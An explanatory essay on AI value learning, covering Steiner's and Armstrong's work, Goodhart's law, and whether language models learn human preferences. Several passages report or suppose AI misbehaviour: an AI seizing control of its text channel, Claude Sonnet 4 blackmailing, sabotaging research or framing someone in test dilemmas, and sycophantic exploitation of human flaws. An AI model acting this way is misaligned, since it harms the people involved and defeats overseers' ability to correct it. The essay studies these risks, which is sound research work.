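The two seem to go together because people evolved an "empathy machine", which lets them understand others by treating them as similar to themselves. Our goals, our understanding of our own rationality and our ways of predicting other people evolved together. People also tend to agree on how to interpret one another, so the interpretation feels like part of the world. To a human, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of a storm than electromagnetism, but it is much more complex for a mind without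 human empathy. Armstrong thinks that an AI could predict human behavior perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong.

This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Veedrac asked about physical people, and explaining where our intuitions come from leaves open whether something in a brain favors one reading. But if Armstrong is right about empathy, there is at least a fact about how people usually interpret one another, and an AI could learn it.

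### Modeling people as they want to be modeled

An AI still has to use some model of people, and *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner's later series of five posts, discusses how it should choose one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. For example, a test of 100 questions may be a good guide to how much students know, but if schools do whatever raises scores, they may end up teaching only those 100 answers.

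In value learning, Goodhart's law usually means that an AI has an imperfect copy of someone's true values and that hard optimization makes the two diverge. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart and rejects it, because there are no true values to compare the copy with. In Steiner's alternative, Relative Goodhart, you can only compare one set of inferred values with another. Several reasonable models of a person may agree in everyday life, and the danger is that an AI will push the world into a state where the models disagree.

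Steiner proposes that the AI choose between models by learning how people want to be modeled, which is one of their meta-preferences. For example, Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but the first preference belongs to a model that divides the day into activities and the second to a model that divides it into brief sensations. An AI that kept Steiner at home eating sugar and never going dancing would resolve the conflict in a way that Steiner rejects. Steiner also doesn't want an AI to use the most detailed model possible, since that model might imply that people want whatever they do.

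This is circular, because an AI has to model people before it can learn how they want to be modeled. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, Steiner accepts the circularity and argues that people may want an AI to reason about them in a certain way without any deep justification. The AI can use its first model to learn what people dislike about that model, and improve it. But Steiner acknowledges that the result depends on the starting point. Even to have the AI learn from humans rather than from evolution, the designers have to make that choice. If two designers choose different starting points and arrive at different values for the same person, neither can appeal to the person's true values to show that the other is wrong.

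Steiner argues that giving up the idea of true values also changes how an AI should handle disagreement between its models. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. If the AI treats them as equally likely guesses at one true answer, it will take the average, (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, and prefer this meal to one that all ten models rate at 10. If there is no true answer, the AI can give more weight to the low ratings and avoid the meal, as Steiner would want.

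The contrast is less sharp than this, since someone who believes in true values can also distrust the 1,000 because the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. In the comments on another post in the series, Steiner agreed that correcting for this bias would keep an AI close to familiar cases.

Another commenter suggested talking about people's many, sometimes conflicting, preferences instead of models. Steiner was happy with the rewording but did not want it to suggest a few dozen inner agents bargaining with one another. Steiner has in mind something more like ten thousand mostly overlapping models, many of which would not look like inner agents. If the proposal can be reworded this way, much of its practical advice may not depend on whether desires are real.

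One reader thought that if there is no fact about what people want, there can be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists ways an AI could behave badly even if people have no true values. The AI might model people in a way they object to, settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or change the world so much that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

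A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* asked how these ideas compare with Armstrong's work. Steiner called the two very similar, and gave Armstrong most of the credit for the ideas that human preferences are underdefined and that it is fine to pick an interpretation that seems good to us. Steiner is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in finding ways for an AI to learn the whole structure of such models. To illustrate the difference, Steiner recalled never using the word "utility" in the series, although the posts do use it in places. The commenter replied that Armstrong thinks the process has to end in a utility function, because an agent that maximizes one will still endorse its goals after reflecting on them, while other agents may not.

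The same commenter doubted that an AI could always stay in situations where its models agree. The future will differ from the past, especially if people ask AIs to invent new technologies, and sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar.

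## Can prediction or language teach an AI the human description?

The AI in *Reducing Goodhart* needs a first model of people to improve on. The easiest way to get one would be to train a large neural network to predict a lot of data about people. Steiner argued in 2019 that this would not be enough, and the language models of the following years are a partial test of his argument.

### Why Steiner said no

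The easiest kind of value learning starts with a hand-written model of a person, with separate parts for beliefs and values, and tunes it to fit data. Steiner saw a trade-off in how to write that model. If the model assumes people are perfectly rational, their values are clear, but the AI must treat everything they do as something they want. It has to conclude that people who buy lottery tickets and don't wear seat belts value the tickets and unbelted driving in themselves, and that people who do too little to prevent human extinction hardly care whether humanity survives. Allowing for laziness and bias avoids these conclusions, but then many sets of values fit the same behavior again.

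Neural networks offer some hope here, because they often find good answers to problems their data do not settle. A large network has enough adjustable numbers to memorize its training examples, which would make it useless on new ones. Engineers discourage memorization by stopping training early or adding a penalty that steers the network toward simpler solutions. Steiner thought it worth testing whether such methods also push a network toward the intentional stance, which may in some sense be the obvious way to model humans. But Steiner expected a penalty favoring the human description would have to be much more complicated than the usual ones. If it is too complicated for anyone to write down, a machine has to learn it, and that learning needs guidance too.

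Steiner once believed that the right model of a human, trained for accuracy, would learn human values automatically. By 2019 Steiner doubted that such a model existed, since any model flexible enough to learn human values could also predict people in some inhuman way. Adding language would not necessarily help. In the comments on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner imagined training an AI on sensory data and messages from people, so that words could later call up the right concepts. Given enough computing power, training for prediction would still push the AI toward finer detail than people use, and its concepts would no longer extend to new cases the way ours do. Steiner called this use of text "cheating" but allowed that some version might work in practice.

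Steiner wanted value learning to use large models, but with a better training target than prediction. Steiner criticized Armstrong's agenda for relying on too many hand-designed parts, and pointed to image recognition, where large networks had beaten carefully engineered features.

### Is this just generalization?

One reader replied that the problem Steiner described in those comments was an ordinary one, generalization, which is how well a system handles cases outside its training data. The reader argued that nobody can build a very capable AI without solving it, so the solution should be available by the time anyone needs it for value learning. The reader also doubted that an AI has to encode the world as we do. Quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the reader pointed out that every brain encodes concepts in its own way, yet travelers who make an honest effort can learn the values of people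 in a foreign country.

Steiner answered that travelers succeed by learning which concepts the locals use, and that they would do much worse if they saw only a snippet of behavior and could not talk to anyone. Many value learning schemes give an AI only a snippet of behavior.

Steiner also denied that generalization depends on the algorithm alone. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helps image classifiers because it favors smooth boundaries between categories, and the categories people care about usually have smooth boundaries. The data do not determine how to generalize beyond them, so that information has to come from the model and the training procedure. The reader thought it could come from experience with other tasks, while Steiner expected that people would have to do hard, complicated work to supply it.

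Steiner then distinguished three things that "generalize well" could mean for an AI trained on people's answers to moral questions:

1. **More of the same.** The AI predicts people's answers to further questions of the kind it has already seen. Most research on classifying images or sentences aims at this.
2. **New situations.** The AI extends answers about everyday life to situations that its training never covered, as the number reader trained on 0 to 20 would have to do with 33.
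3. **Better answers than people gave.** Some programs learn Atari video games from human demonstrations and end up playing better than the demonstrators. To do this they need a model of the human, and programmers usually write it by hand.

An AI can get better at predicting more of the same without getting better at correcting people's mistakes or extending their judgments to new situations. Suppose people get 5 moral questions in 100 wrong. An AI that copies them perfectly scores 100 on prediction but gets the same 5 wrong, while an AI that corrects the mistakes scores 95. The score also gives no information about which extension to new situations people would accept.

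The reader thought that an AI could close the gap by asking people questions. It would find every reasonable way to generalize, construct cases where these give different answers, and question people until it was confident about what they wanted. This method, known in machine learning as active learning, would settle many practical doubts, such as whether someone who wants to stay healthy would accept an artificial heart. But no choice between foods distinguishes the strawberry lover from the strawberry hater who plans backwards. The AI could ask directly, but a hater who also says the opposite of what they mean would claim to love strawberries. The answer helps only if the AI assumes that people usually report their tastes correctly. That assumption is sensible, and it is an example of the information about people that Steiner thinks an AI needs.

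Steiner's main worry about active learning was that people are unreliable. The cases an AI is most unsure about may be the ones people find hardest, and people may answer confidently anyway. People may also say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. Steiner therefore wanted the AI to model the people who answer and to treat their preferences as part of that model.

The reader objected that if nobody's judgment is good enough, nobody can build a safe AI and we might as well give up. The reader then asked whether Steiner would trust a faithful digital copy of a benevolent person. Steiner guessed that a copy of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would go back to work on alignment, which might be useful but would leave the copy with the same problem to solve. A system that only copies a person's decisions, as an image classifier copies labels, would not even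 work on alignment.

Researchers have since built systems that ask people about their goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes one that keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, with a probability for each, and updates it during a conversation. The design draws on cognitive science research showing that people partly construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them. If so, two careful questioners could infer different values for the same person because they asked different questions.

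### A direction called "human values"

Steiner also tried to design a scheme that would learn the human description from language, and later published a post-mortem of it. Steiner observed that it is easy to build a camera that looks for cats when someone types "cat", but much harder to build one that looks for what is best in life. A classifier may recognize dogs by the texture of their fur and fail on a hairless dog. Steiner hoped that an AI that had to form a concept for each word would learn what people mean by "dog", and perhaps by "human values".

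The scheme has four steps:

1. The AI learns to compress what it senses into an abstract representation of the state of the world, and to reconstruct the original from it.
2. It learns to do the same with sentences, using the same kind of representation.
3. It practices translating between the two, using scenes that people have described in words. Because the first two steps need no descriptions, it should need fewer of these pairs.
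4. The designers enter phrases such as "human values satisfied". These pick out a direction in the space of representations, and the AI chooses actions that move the world that way.

The words have to attach to the AI's model of the world rather than to its raw camera images, or the AI might care only about what its camera shows. The wording also matters. An AI told to reach states described by "you did what we wanted" might change what people want, so Steiner suggested phrases like "human values as of 2020". Steiner hoped the representation would contain enough common sense that even a slightly wrong direction would lead to good outcomes, and thought researchers might be able to test this.

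One commenter objected that the AI would try to take over the source of its text, a problem that resembles the plastic strawberries. If the AI learns that the world is good when a certain sentence arrives, it can very reliably make the world "good" by controlling the keyboard.

Steiner agreed that this was serious. Training on described scenes pushes toward it, because the most accurate way to predict the descriptions is to model the physical process that produces them. But the first two steps look for patterns that language and the world share. In ordinary language, people would describe a world where the AI has seized its keyboard by saying "a swarm of nanomachines has been released to protect the text channel", and few would say that human values are satisfied there. Steiner then noticed that, with unlimited computing power, these steps would also find how the text depends on the keyboard,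 and he was unsure how much this mattered.

The reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, liked the general idea of giving instructions to an AI with common sense. The reviewer expected machine learning to produce common sense anyway, and thought the hard part would be using it to interpret instructions correctly and turn them into actions. An AI that understood an instruction would also understand not to carry it to extremes. But the scheme had no protection against Goodhart's law. Steiner thought the scheme might help an AI turn "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but doubted that it would model people as they want to be modeled.

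### Asking a language model what people want

At the end of *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, Steiner joked about solving AI safety by asking GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, what the human wants. Steiner had seriously suggested that if a good model of human values formed as a by-product of other training, people might be able to access it by asking questions, without finding it inside the network. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, but the most likely next words after a question about the year of the Magna Carta are also the answer.

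Matthew Barnett made a similar case for GPT-4 in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long described value identification as difficult. Value identification means producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with someone who wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building but forgets to say she should be unharmed.

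GPT-4 rarely makes that kind of mistake. Barnett pointed out that it usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. It also gives those answers openly, whereas an AI that only understood human values might lie or stay silent. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution to value identification, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's.

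GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting text, and it describes people in terms of wants and beliefs, which counts against part of Steiner's "no". It probably does this because the people who wrote the text had already chosen that level of abstraction. That fits Steiner's conclusion that an AI needs information from humans about humans, but it suggests that prediction can extract a lot of that information. Steiner's claim about drift concerned an AI with vast resources, which might predict a sentence best by simulating the writer's brain. Language models are nowhere near that limit. Their answers also don't show which concepts they use internally, and Steiner had warned that a machine could hold a decent conversation without taking the intentional stance.

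*Natural Categories Update* argues that neural networks learn categories close enough to ours for people to point at them. Its main example is textual inversion, which uses a few pictures of an object to find the matching spot in an image model's internal representation. This is a reason to worry less that a few examples would usually lead an AI to an alien concept. But pictures of a convincing plastic strawberry would probably lead to much the same spot as pictures of a real one, so the technique shows more about how things look than about what people value.

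Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's predictions is very different from getting it into the AI's preferences. Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to predict people well, and compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Human values are complicated, which makes them harder to instill as preferences, even if the AI can predict them well. Barnett answered that the essay had never claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people.

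Barnett accepted another participant's summary of his point, which was that designers no longer have to spell out human values because a short piece of code can call GPT and ask it what is good. Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, while a language model inside the AI could use all the information the AI has.

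The most useful reply for Steiner's purposes was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Human values would have to become easier to specify relative to the alternatives, but specifying the reverse of someone's values still takes only one more step than specifying the values themselves.

### What tests of goal inference measure

Researchers have also tested whether language models can work out what an agent wants from what it does. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model takes several preferences an agent might have, estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and updates the probability of each preference as the agent acts. In one study, the researchers gave every model the same list of possible preferences and ten sequences of actions, each consistent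 with a different set of preference rankings. The models included GPT-4o, Mixtral and LLaMA 3. The researchers compared the results with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

The test can distinguish hypotheses only if they predict different choices. Suppose the list contains "prefers strawberries" and "prefers biscuits", both equally likely at first, and the person picks their preferred food 9 times in 10. After the person picks strawberries twice, the probability of "prefers strawberries" is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. But suppose the list also contains a third, equally likely hypothesis, "hates strawberries and plans backwards", which predicts the same choices as "prefers strawberries". After two strawberries, these two hypotheses each have a probability of about 0.497, and further choices will never separate them.

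A model can therefore match the formula perfectly only because somebody has already drawn up a sensible list. The result is evidence of how well models predict and interpret people within the human description, but not of where they get that description. An earlier study in the same paper is more relevant to Steiner because the model wrote its own hypotheses, which captured different preferences the agent might have. If language models regularly suggest ordinary tastes and leave out backwards planners, they have learned something from text that they could not have learned from choices alone.

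*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the reward and the planner together, but its agents are language models playing games. When asked about their preferences, these agents gave answers that suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their choices did. The estimates carried over from one game to another and generally predicted choices at least as well as assuming that the agents would play optimally for the priorities in their instructions.

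As with the strawberries, successful prediction does not show that the estimated preferences are the right ones. The gap between answers and choices is closer to Steiner's problem, since people who say they want to eat better but eat Doritos show the same gap. The researchers at least had a record of what they had instructed their agents to care about, which nobody has for people.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

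An AI may also describe people's wants correctly and then do something else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a gap between the preferences that a range of recent language models express and what motivates their behavior, but it studied the models' own preferences. Experiments at Anthropic are more relevant to the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of these examples. The researchers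 achieved the same improvement with a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

Claude Sonnet 4 had written that advice itself. It drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. So a model that could write excellent moral advice when given the right principles had been acting badly in about a fifth of the dilemmas.

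The model's good judgments did not ensure good behavior, which supports Yudkowsky's distinction. But the comparison with ball bearings understates what the model knew. At least in these tests, its own advice, written with some help from a document people had supplied, was enough to change how it acted in a very different kind of situation.

The experiments also illustrate the difference between doing well in familiar situations and doing well in new ones. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. The experiments provide evidence about how to get an AI to act well, but little evidence about whether it has the right description of people, since the researchers had already decided what counted as misbehavior.

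### Mistaking flaws for values

In more recent comments, from an account once named Manfred, Steiner worries about an AI that acts on its best understanding of human values but is mistaken about them. Experiments tend to expose false scientific beliefs eventually, but ethics does not "hit back" in this way. An AI can therefore mistake systematic human flaws for things that people value, and people may approve of the result because it exploits those flaws. Steiner calls this "sycophancy++".

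Suppose people give higher ratings to advisers who praise their plans. An AI trained on these ratings cannot tell from them alone whether people value praise or have a weakness for it. This is the same problem as separating a person's reward from their planner. More ratings will not help if the same weakness affects all of them.

Steiner offers no measurements, but the argument shows a limit of Barnett's standard. An AI that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person may share that person's blind spots, and comparing its answers with people's will not reveal them. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment. That seems right for a chatbot whose users can check its advice, and Steiner agrees that alignment is easier while people can still oversee an AI well. Steiner is more concerned about an AI that carries out large plans after merely convincing people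 they are good, or one that helps design its successor's motivations. People might then have few chances to discover and correct the mistake.
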